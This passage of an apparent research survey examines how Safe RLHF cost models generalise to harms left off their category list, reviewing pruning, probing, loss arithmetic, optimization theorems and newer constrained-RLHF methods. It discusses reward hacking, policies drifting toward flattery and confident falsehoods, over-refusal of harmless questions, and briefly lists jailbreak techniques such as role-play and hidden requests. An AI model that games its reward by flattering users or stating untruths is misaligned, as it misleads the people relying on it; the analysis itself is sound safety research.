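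Several researchers have looked inside ordinary chat models to see whether they contain a general feature of harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning, which means setting individual weights to zero and observing what the model can no longer do.

They began with harmful requests and a model's harmful answers to them. For each weight W they computed

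I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. The score estimates what would happen if W were zero. A negative score means that the harmful answer would become less probable, so the weight helps to produce it. The researchers spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions and pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

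To test whether different harms depend on the same weights, the researchers chose the weights using one category of harm and measured harmful answers in another. The five categories were malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. When they chose the weights using malware and tested on privacy violation, they removed requests that belong to both, such as writing malware that steals personal data. They also disabled the models' refusals and began each answer with a compliant opening, so that a rise in refusals could not explain the results.

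Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. For example, weights chosen using malware requests also contributed to hate speech and adult content. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. The shared weights are only part of the mechanism, because even pruning weights chosen using all kinds of harmful request only reduced the average harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under this attack from 0.67 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

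A cost model judges answers rather than writing them, and Orgad and colleagues found that models use largely different weights for the two tasks. Among the sets of weights for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, no two shared more than 3.3% of their combined weights. After pruning, models could still recognize harmful requests they could no longer answer well. Malware and hate speech may therefore share weights when a model writes them but not when it judges them.

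The result also depended on safety training. With refusals disabled and accuracy on trivia questions falling by at most five points, pruning reduced harmful output by 82.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 12.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. The cost models in Safe RLHF and BeaverTails started from LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, neither of which had comparable safety training.

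Linear probes come closer to what a cost model does. A probe is a linear classifier that reads a network's internal state. It has the same form as the cost model's final layer, but fitting it does not change the network. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. On prompts chosen to make vocabulary a poor guide to harm, these probes clearly outperformed classifiers that saw only the text. Some recognition of harm therefore seems to come from general language training.

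Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested probes on categories left out of the fitting data. Their main question was whether models with different designs represent harm in the same way. In one experiment, they held out a different BeaverTails category in each of 14 runs. They used a rotation to transfer a probe from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba, which has a different internal design, and measured how well the probe separated the held-out harm from benign prompts.

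They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 1.00, compared with 0.51 for a control in which they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts. The probe beat the control for all 14 categories.

BeaverTails makes this task easy because its harmful prompts look so different from benign ones. Bosco and Srinivasan also used XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. One prompt might ask how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. When each category was held out in turn, a probe fitted directly to Falcon-Mamba averaged 0.95 but scored only 0.78 on discrimination.

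A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts. In another XSTest experiment, a direction fitted to 64 labeled prompts from other categories reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the unseen category. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, it caught only 62.8% of the harmful ones.

### What the shared part leaves out

A probe can score well on unseen categories by responding to an alarming tone. Tsatsos tested for this with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of them. Their advantage over text-only classifiers also shrank in some models, from 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on the new prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A cost model that did the same would be poor at detecting flattery or bad pension advice, which usually sound friendly and reasonable.

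Harms also differ in ways that a shared feature doesn't capture. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that separate probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm were highly accurate in two chat models. However, each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions, so it could easily have detected the topic rather than the harm.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic by pairing closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. They made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, plus 100 pairs drawn from all the categories.

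For each set they subtracted the average internal state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. This gave a direction v(c) for each category c and a general direction v(g) for harm as a whole. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

r(c) = v(c) − ( v(c) · u ) u,

where u is v(g) scaled to length one. What remains, the category residual r(c), is at right angles to the general direction. To find out whether it still contained information about harm, they added it to a model's internal state while the model read a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether that instruction could cause harm. If the residual contained only the topic, the answer should have stayed "No".

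In all three models tested, the answer often changed to "Certainly" for the hate and violence category and for adult content. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hate residual raised the rate by 60.6 percentage points. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The effects were weak or close to zero for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

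This counts against the strongest form of the view. If hate speech were missing from the harm list, a cost model could learn the general direction from other harms and still miss part of what marks hate speech as harmful. But the separation is incomplete, because adding a residual at one layer usually moved the model's state toward the general direction at later layers. Category-specific signals can therefore feed into a shared one.

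The weak residuals are more encouraging, since they would be expected if the general direction contained most of the harm signal for fraud or financial advice. One harmful prompt in the financial category is a request for a plan to move all of someone's savings into a single meme stock. Such a plan closely resembles the lawful but ruinous advice that the harm lists tend to miss. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, so they studied advice that the models already treated as off-limits. They also derived the general direction from examples of every category. Because of these choices, the experiment cannot show how a model would treat a harm absent from its safety training.

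### From a shared representation to a high cost

The evidence closest to a real cost model comes from *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal state as a small number of active features, in this case out of 16,384. It ranked the features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o described the top feature as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, which spans several categories of the list.

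If the network had learned harm in general, one would expect a feature this broad. But the researchers identified 32 safety-related features, so there may be many specific detectors alongside it. Their reward models also learned from comparisons alone, without the sign terms that set a cost model's boundary at zero. And the researchers did not separate listed from unlisted harms, so the top feature might cover only harms in the training data.

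Even if a network has a general feature of harm, its final layer may not use it. One cost model might rely on this feature and another on 14 detectors, and both could give a drug recipe a cost of +3 and a pancake recipe −3. For a harmful answer outside the list, the first might give +2 and the second −3. Their training losses could still be identical, so the loss on listed harms doesn't favor the general feature. A general feature may be easier to learn, but drug names and slurs are easy cues too. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing, and failed on new kinds of data.

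A general feature also has to respond to the unlisted harm in question. Most of the harms in these experiments are flagrant, such as malware, illegal drugs and violence, and a reader can often recognize them from the request alone. The probes and the category residuals come from the network's state on requests. With flattery, confident falsehoods or bad advice, the request is usually innocent and the harm is in the answer. For example, such a probe should not flag a user's request for an opinion on a business plan. A cost model also takes the answer as input, so it could detect the harm, but the probe results provide little evidence that it would.

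Orgad and colleagues found some signs that less familiar misbehavior works differently. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Pruning the weights for harmful answers before this fine-tuning reduced the bad behavior only in some cases, and much less than pruning weights chosen to reduce it. The shared mechanism for answering harmful requests therefore doesn't explain every way a model can give harmful answers.

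That mechanism also extended to harmless requests. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to the questions' similarity to financial requests that models learn to refuse. If a cost model generalizes in the same way, its scores for text outside the list will depend more on resemblance to listed harms than on harmfulness. It might then penalize both instructions for an unfamiliar crime and a sensible answer about investment risk, but give a low cost to praise for a hopeless business plan.

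The safety labels can make this worse. Whenever annotators mark an unlisted harm as safe, a general feature of harm predicts the opposite label, so training reduces the cost model's reliance on that feature.

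## The view that a harm left off the list becomes a permitted one

On a second view, leaving a harm off the list amounts to permitting it, which may be the case if safe labels can weaken a general feature of harm. Annotators label an answer "safe" if it falls under none of the 14 categories, but the cost loss treats that label as evidence that the answer is harmless in every respect. Each answer labeled safe despite an unlisted harm then trains the cost model to give low scores to similar answers.

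*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls the general problem *choice set misspecification*. When the available labels don't cover everything annotators have in mind, a learner can misinterpret their choices. An annotator who notices a fifteenth kind of harm has no label for it. BeaverTails annotators could at least rate their confidence in a label from 0 to 3, but the cost loss doesn't use these ratings.

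### Labeled safe or never seen

The argument so far applies only to unlisted harms that appear in the training answers, where annotators see them and label them safe. If an unlisted harm never appears there, it has no label, and the cost model has to extrapolate from other harms.

When a harm left off the list appears in the training data labeled safe, the cost model learns from a false label. More data of the same kind strengthens the error, and a general concept of harm has to outweigh many contrary examples. If the harm never appears in the data, the model may assign it a high or low cost, depending on what it learned from the listed harms, and no label contradicts a general concept of harm if it has one. The claim that omission works as an instruction is therefore much stronger for harms labeled safe than for harms absent from the data.

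### What the loss does with a false account of January 6

The January 6 example in the BeaverTails guide is a clear case of a harm labeled safe. The model's answer describes an invented Ukrainian election, which Volodymyr Zelensky wins with 73% of the vote, and the guide allows the error because it doesn't involve safety, law or morality.

Suppose this false account is in the training data. It is labeled safe (s = −1), so its sign term is −log σ(−C). Suppose also that another answer to the same question insults one side in American politics and is labeled unsafe. Annotators must rank every unsafe answer below every safe one, so they rank the false account as less harmful than the insult. The comparison term for the pair is −log σ( C(insult) − C(false account) ). In the table, the insult's cost is fixed at +2 and the false account's cost varies.

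| Cost of the false account | Sign term, labeled safe | Comparison with the insult | Sign term if labeled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 4.02 |

Both terms shrink as the false account's cost falls. The sign term is 0.69 at a cost of 0 and 0.13 at a cost of −2. Each pairing with a listed harm lowers the cost further. The last column shows that an "unsafe" label would have pushed the cost up instead.

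The pressure weakens as the cost falls, but neither term pushes the cost back up. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores, equal to 0.01 times the squared cost. If this penalty were the only thing opposing the sign term, the false account would settle at a cost of roughly −3.

Pairing the false account with an accurate answer can have the opposite effect. Both answers are safe, and annotators should prefer the one with more objective evidence, so they may rank the false account as more harmful. Suppose they always do, and the accurate answer has a cost of −6. The sum of the false account's sign term and the comparison term is then lowest when the false account has a cost of −3, halfway between the accurate answer's cost and zero. Training would still class the falsehood as safe, but as clearly less safe than the truth.

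This correction depends on consistent rankings. Two annotators who each ranked the pair correctly 75% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time, close to the 61% agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails. At that level of consistency, the lowest sum moves to a cost of about −4.9, and most of the gap between truth and falsehood disappears.

### How the same answer can earn a reward

The false account may also rank high for helpfulness, because BeaverTails annotators ignore correctness in that ranking and favor persuasive, specific and credible answers. The account names a winner, gives a vote share and adds historical background. An honest answer from a model that doesn't know the facts would be vaguer. An annotator who took the question to be about the attack on the US Capitol could rank the false account low for being off-topic, as the guide directs, but not for being false.

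Suppose the reward model gives the false account +2 and the honest answer 0, while the cost model gives them −3 and −4. With λ at 0.5, R − λC is 3.5 for the false account and 2 for the honest answer, so training favors the false one. The honest answer has the lower cost, but the difference is too small to offset the false account's higher reward. This should happen less often with PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators put accuracy first when they rank helpfulness.

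Dai and colleagues partly repeated the omission when they evaluated their models. Their instructions to GPT-4 for judging harmlessness list the same 14 categories, but those for judging helpfulness put accurate information first. A false account of history could therefore lose points for helpfulness in the evaluation, even though annotators following the training guide had to disregard its falsehood.

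### Which harms reach the annotators

Annotators can label a harm only if some prompt leads the model to produce it. Ji and colleagues took their questions from more than 28,000 red-team prompts, most written to provoke a model into harmful answers. Alpaca-7B supplied the answers, which averaged 61 words. People who write such prompts try to obtain drug recipes or slurs. They have little reason to share a poem and ask for an opinion, so flattery probably appears rarely in the answers.

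Safe RLHF used a wider mix of prompts, including some unrelated to safety. Answers to ordinary questions contain errors, so annotators probably saw many false statements and labeled them safe. Dependence on the model and damage from an agent's actions are better examples of harms that annotators never saw, because a single short answer is unlikely to show either.

Red-teaming widened the data mainly by adding new ways to elicit familiar harms. Dai and colleagues sort their successful attacks into four types. In one, the model refuses but gives harmful details anyway. The other three use role-play, ask for the advantages of something harmful, or hide a harmful request inside a larger instruction, such as one to write a Python program. Most of their examples concern murder, slavery, or racial and religious prejudice. Red-teamers need an idea of what counts as unsafe before they can search for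 unsafe answers, and they get one from the list.

The mix of labels may also affect how a cost model scores unfamiliar answers. If a share p of the labels is "unsafe" and the model has no other information about an answer, the sign terms are smallest at a constant cost of ln( p / (1 − p) ). That cost is 0 when half the answers are unsafe, as in the first round of Safe RLHF, and −2.1 when one in nine is unsafe, as in the third. Neural networks won't necessarily fall back on this average, but to the extent that they do, later rounds make "safe" the default for unfamiliar answers.

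Repeated rounds can also lead annotators to label a previously unseen harm as safe. Casper and colleagues point out that when a policy generates the data for its own reward model, features with overestimated rewards become more common and underestimated ones disappear. Developers usually respond by collecting fresh labels, as Dai and colleagues did in every round. But suppose the policy starts to flatter users because the cost model's training data contained no flattery. Flattering answers then appear in the next round's data, and annotators who find no category for them mark them safe. Only the harmlessness rankings could then correct the error.

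### A theorem about omitted attributes

Casper and colleagues consider errors in learned rewards a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because a reward model can generalize badly even from correct labels, and optimization then exploits its mistakes. They argue that reward models tend to be inaccurate on unfamiliar text, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". In support, they cite a theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) about objectives that omit something people care about.

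In the theorem, a state of the world is a list of numbers s, one for each attribute that matters to a person. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with G(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where G also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. A machine maximizes a proxy, which rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

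The main condition is that for every utility level u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility down to u or below, for any u, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without compactness, this result fails for some incomplete proxy.

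The proof of the main direction takes three steps.

1. Choose a level u and consider all possible states with utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy value.
2. From that state, lower an ignored attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state is still possible, and its proxy value is higher.
3. No state with utility of at least u has a proxy value that high. A machine that keeps raising the proxy must eventually pass this value, and its utility is then below u.

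A small example satisfies the conditions. Let a be helpfulness and t truthfulness, with U = −e^(−a) − e^(−t) and a + t ≤ 0. Each attribute matters more when it is scarcer. The machine maximizes a alone and starts at a = −1, t = 1, where utility is −3.09. Moving to a = 0, t = 0 raises utility to its maximum of −2. By a = 3, t = −3, utility has fallen to −20.1. Pursuing the incomplete objective therefore raises utility at first and lowers it only after a passes 0.

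### Whether the assumptions hold for Safe RLHF

The theorem's proxy doesn't depend on the omitted attribute at all, but the reward and cost models process the whole response, so an unlisted harm can affect their scores, for better or worse. Harmlessness rankings that favor accurate answers would make the scores better than the theorem's proxy. A helpfulness ranking that favors confident but made-up answers would make them worse, because the score would rise as truthfulness fell.

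It is also less clear that the attributes compete for a limited resource. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system divides limited attention among advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. An answer about January 6 can be true, polite and helpful at once, and a model that has learned the facts can state them without sacrificing any of these. The attributes conflict when the model hasn't learned the facts, because it can then give only an honest but vague answer or a specific but invented one. The theorem fits this case much better, though a wrong election date does far less damage than advice that costs someone their savings.

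Safe RLHF also stops well short of complete optimization. Each round made three or four passes over about 5,000 prompts, and the researchers chose a saved version from before over-optimization set in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more hopeful result for limited optimization. They prove that small gains in the proxy are real gains if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the starting point and the machine wastes no resources.

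Reducing the listed harms was probably the most valuable change available in the first round, since human evaluators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. For Beaver-v3 the figure was 2.45%, so further reductions were worth less and the omitted harms had become relatively more important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as priorities shift. Dai and colleagues fitted new reward and cost models for every round but kept the same 14 categories throughout.

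The KL penalty is the most obvious protection that the theorem leaves out. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a guard against exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. It works best against strange text that the reference model almost never produces, and less well against flattery and confident errors, which the reference model already produces often. If one answer in ten contains such a flaw, making such answers ten times as probable adds a penalty of only 0.23 points at β = 0.1, and a small advantage in reward would outweigh that.

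Research on the KL penalty since the theorem gives some reassurance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can bring large real gains, and the reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed. But small errors can also encourage an unlisted harm. A cost model that consistently scores flattery a few points too low pushes training toward it.

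Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that limited optimization can help even when the proxy contains very little information about what people want. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength will improve on an uninformed starting point. The proof doesn't identify which combination, so it cannot confirm that β = 0.1 and 14 categories are a safe choice.

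### When harms are correlated

In the theorem, a machine can lower one attribute while raising another, but real harms often occur together. In BeaverTails, the labels for hate speech and discrimination have a correlation of 0.41. If one of the two were missing from the list, training against the other would probably reduce both. Such correlations are the best reason to expect less damage than the theorem predicts.

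Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that correlations can also make an omission worse. They trained a three-billion-parameter chat model using a reward model, a KL penalty and a length penalty, and did four training runs at each strength of the length penalty.

| | No length charge | Strongest length charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
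| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to reward confidence. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

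This is good evidence that training against one measured flaw can worsen an unmeasured one, even with a KL penalty. But length and confidence are directly linked, because hedging takes words. A constraint on listed harms would need a comparable link to an unlisted harm, and some correlations have little effect. In a separate set of 14,375 answers from eight models, those that sided with a user whom others had judged at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, yet the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

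Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model, with identical test results but different outcomes after training. By the same reasoning, a cost model's accuracy on held-out safety labels cannot show whether Safe RLHF makes unlisted harms more common, so researchers have to measure those harms in the trained policy.

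How much harms have in common also affects how much a list would have to contain. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can usually fix any particular failure once they find it, but they argue that the possible failures are too numerous to exclude in advance. They derive a minimum for the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) · D.

Here D reflects the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. If p is one in a million, the agent needs about a million times as much information, because it will be unable to bring about most of the acceptable outcomes it knows of.

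This bound describes an agent that optimizes its objective perfectly over long sequences of events, which is very different from a seven-billion-parameter model that writes one answer at a time. It also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous, but they still treat the groups as independent. If a cost model can learn something about fraud from examples of theft, the groups are not independent, and a finite list could cover harms outside its own categories.

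## The view that the cost model's training matters more than the list

Some critics worry more about how training uses the safety labels than about what the labels contain. Even a complete list would help little if the cost model learned the wrong thing from it, or if training enforced the cost too loosely. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make both criticisms of Safe RLHF and propose a replacement, CS-RLHF, with a new cost model and a new penalty.

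### Comparisons that outweigh labels

In Safe RLHF, each prompt receives three to six responses. A set of k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push the cost of a safe response above zero.

Their counterexample has a very safe response y₁, whose cost they fix at −0.9, and a response y₂ that annotators label safe but always rank as more harmful than y₁. (A third, unsafe response plays no part in the calculation.) With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on the cost of y₂ is

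L(C₂) = −N · log σ( C₂ + 0.9 ) − K · log σ( −C₂ ).

The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it down. The loss is lowest where the two forces balance, which happens when

N/K = σ(C₂) · ( 1 + e^(C₂ + 0.9) ).

At C₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 2. Five responses give two comparisons per label, so y₂ gets a cost of about +0.1. The cost model then classifies y₂ as unsafe, although every label y₂ received was "safe".

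The algebra is right, but the result depends on the cost of y₁ staying at −0.9. With two comparisons per label, the cost of y₂ turns positive only if the cost of y₁ is above about −1.1. If y₁ had a cost of −3, the target for the average response in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the same effect would take about 22 responses per prompt.

A more serious problem is that the example counts each label once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published adds the sign terms of both responses for every pair, so a response that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. The ratio is then one to one however many responses there are, and y₂ settles at −0.45, which is still safe. The counterexample therefore applies only to a variant of the published loss. Another example in the same appendix reverses Dai and colleagues' convention by treating the safer response as the winner of the harm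 comparison. In the correct order, its loss is about 0.44, not the 12.212 that Pandit and colleagues report.

With unlisted harms, pressure from the rankings would not even clearly be a fault. When an answer is labeled safe because no category covers its harm, the rankings may be the only thing that counts against it.

### Alarming words

Pandit and colleagues also present evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to words than to meaning. They scored harmless answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where scores above 0.5 count as unsafe.

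| Harmless answer | Safe RLHF cost model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A lock can't be picked without a lockpick, so call a locksmith | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Refusal to help trick officials into revealing data | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Refusal to suggest a place for a murder | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| How forensic laboratories detect poison | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| How to crush the competition at a bake sale | 0.72 | 0.42 |
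| Ways of killing time at an airport | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Alarming words may not fully explain these errors. The same cost model classed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. On 1,000 labeled test examples from Safe RLHF's own data, it correctly labeled all 534 unsafe answers but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. A model that labels nearly everything unsafe may simply have its zero, the score that divides safe from unsafe, in the wrong place. Separating the two explanations would require the cost model's scores for ordinary answers without alarming words, but Pandit and colleagues list only the new classifier's scores for those.

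The test's 58% accuracy also conflicts with the original work, in which Dai and colleagues measured between 84.5% and 95.6% on safety labels. A different model version, input format or score conversion could explain the gap. Some reliance on alarming words remains plausible, since Tsatsos found it in linear probes, but the gap makes the locksmith answer's score of 0.80 weaker evidence about the published cost model.

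The replacement is an ordinary classifier. Pandit and colleagues retrained the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta, and added an output for the probability that an answer is unsafe. They used about 2,500 prompt-answer pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe, and no rankings. Many examples were deliberately tricky, such as harmless answers about hacking in a classroom.

When they trained the same classifier on Safe RLHF's data instead, it correctly identified 444 of the 466 safe answers and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. This is the cleanest comparison, because the definition of harm stayed the same and only the training changed. But it does not show that dropping the rankings made the difference, because LLaMA-2-7B-chat had already been through safety training, unlike the LLaMA-7B model behind the original cost model.

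Pandit and colleagues then trained four policies, one for each combination of cost model and way of enforcing the limit. Human evaluators judged the policies' answers to prompts from the researchers' own collection and from JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe answers, own prompts | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
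| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

This result is the best support for the view that learning and enforcement matter a lot. Each change helped by itself, and together they helped more than their separate gains would suggest. But the new classifier came with new labels as well as a new training method, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of its effect came from the way the cost model learned and how much from what its labels counted as harm. The result is also hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain safety classifier made a poor cost signal.

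If a cost model relies on alarming words, it will tend to miss unlisted harms that sound friendly, such as flattery and bad pension advice. Adding these harms to the list would help only if the new examples forced the cost model to learn something other than vocabulary.

Sensitivity to individual words could also push the policy toward flattery. An honest reply about the business plan might mention debt, fraud or bankruptcy, while a flattering one would stay pleasant. A cost model that penalizes a refusal for calling something dangerous might well penalize the warning more than the flattery.

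### Stricter limits on the learned cost

The objection to enforcement is that Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. Because none of these costs is negative, their average can be zero only if every answer is safe. Later methods tighten the constraint in other ways.

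CS-RLHF trains the policy to maximize J(R) − λ · max(v, 0), where v is the average cost minus the limit and the penalty weight λ is fixed at 20. Training applies the penalty only in batches whose average cost is over the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε when λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. (Their proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a nonnegative average reward. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, λ must be twice as large.) With rewards of up to 10, λ = 20 would allow an excess of 0.5, which is half the classifier's range. Because the penalty still applies to an average, safe answers can offset an unsafe one. λ also needs some tuning, since a value of 30 kept every answer on the safe side but made many of them less helpful.

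High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues, deals with the risk that a policy meets the limit only by luck. During training it limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which leaves a margin for error. It then tests the finished policy on prompts kept out of training and releases it only if

average cost + t · s/√m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the average is −0.2, s is 4 and the accepted risk of error is 10%. With 4,000 prompts the left side is −0.12 and the policy passes. With 100 prompts it is about +0.32, and the method returns no policy at all. In 30 trials at that risk level, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. It also concerns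 a cost model trained without the sign terms, whose zero has no fixed connection to the safety labels.

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, looks at the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the policy's answers and the reference model's answers by cost, then compares the costs at each rank q:

∫ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ.

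The improvements must add up to at least κ, which the researchers set to 10, and developers can give extra weight to the highest-cost answers. The formula ignores any rank at which the policy got worse. A policy that improved by 12 at nine tenths of the ranks would score 10.8 and pass, even if its worst tenth became more harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that passing doesn't by itself guarantee a safer distribution. The learned cost model classified 97% of answers as safe when the weight was on the highest-cost answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, a small difference given the variation between runs.

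SafeDPO removes the cost model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As *Suan* (2026) describes, each answer in its data also has a safe or unsafe label. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses the preference. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which *BSO* (2026) describes as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the optimization problem. SafeDPO needs to train only one model, but Du and colleagues report clearly better results with their own two-model method and attribute SafeDPO's weaker performance to inefficient learning of costs. When both answers are labeled safe, SafeDPO keeps the original preference, so a flattering answer that people found more helpful than a candid one is still preferred.

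### What a guarantee on cost leaves out

All these guarantees concern the learned cost or the safety label. If a policy replaced each of its candid answers with a flattering one of exactly the same cost, the average cost, the held-out test results and the distribution of costs would not change, so the policy would still pass every check. Stricter enforcement makes the policy follow the cost model more closely, including where annotators' labels treated a harm missing from the list as safe.

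Weighting the tail doesn't help with such harms either. If the cost model has learned to give flattery a low cost, flattering answers fall at the low end of the cost distribution, far from the tail that RAD weights most heavily.

Some repairs may remove protection. CS-RLHF's classifier is trained without rankings, so it can't learn whatever they contain about unlisted harms. Its penalty, unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, also falls to zero whenever the average is within the limit. The choice between a flattering answer and a candid one then depends only on the helpfulness score and the KL penalty.

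The new classifier widens the definition of harm in one respect. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user seems to intend. This rule doesn't need a separate category for each crime, so it can cover misuse that nobody thought to list. It can also be very strict. For example, they label unsafe an answer that suggests secret codes and the Tor browser as ways for citizens in a dystopian novel to smuggle information past surveillance.

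This rule doesn't cover ordinary falsehood and flattery, because an invented election result or praise for a bad poem seldom helps anyone commit a crime. Some answers that Pandit and colleagues present as successes show this gap. Asked how to launder money through a business, the CS-RLHF policy replies that "it is not possible to launder money through a business" because laundering is illegal. Its locksmith answer says that no tricks or tools make picking a lock easier. Both statements are false, yet the answers count as safe. They show that a policy can satisfy a carefully trained cost model by saying something untrue, though a few examples can't show how often this happens or whether the constraint caused it.

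## The view that the list should be extended or replaced

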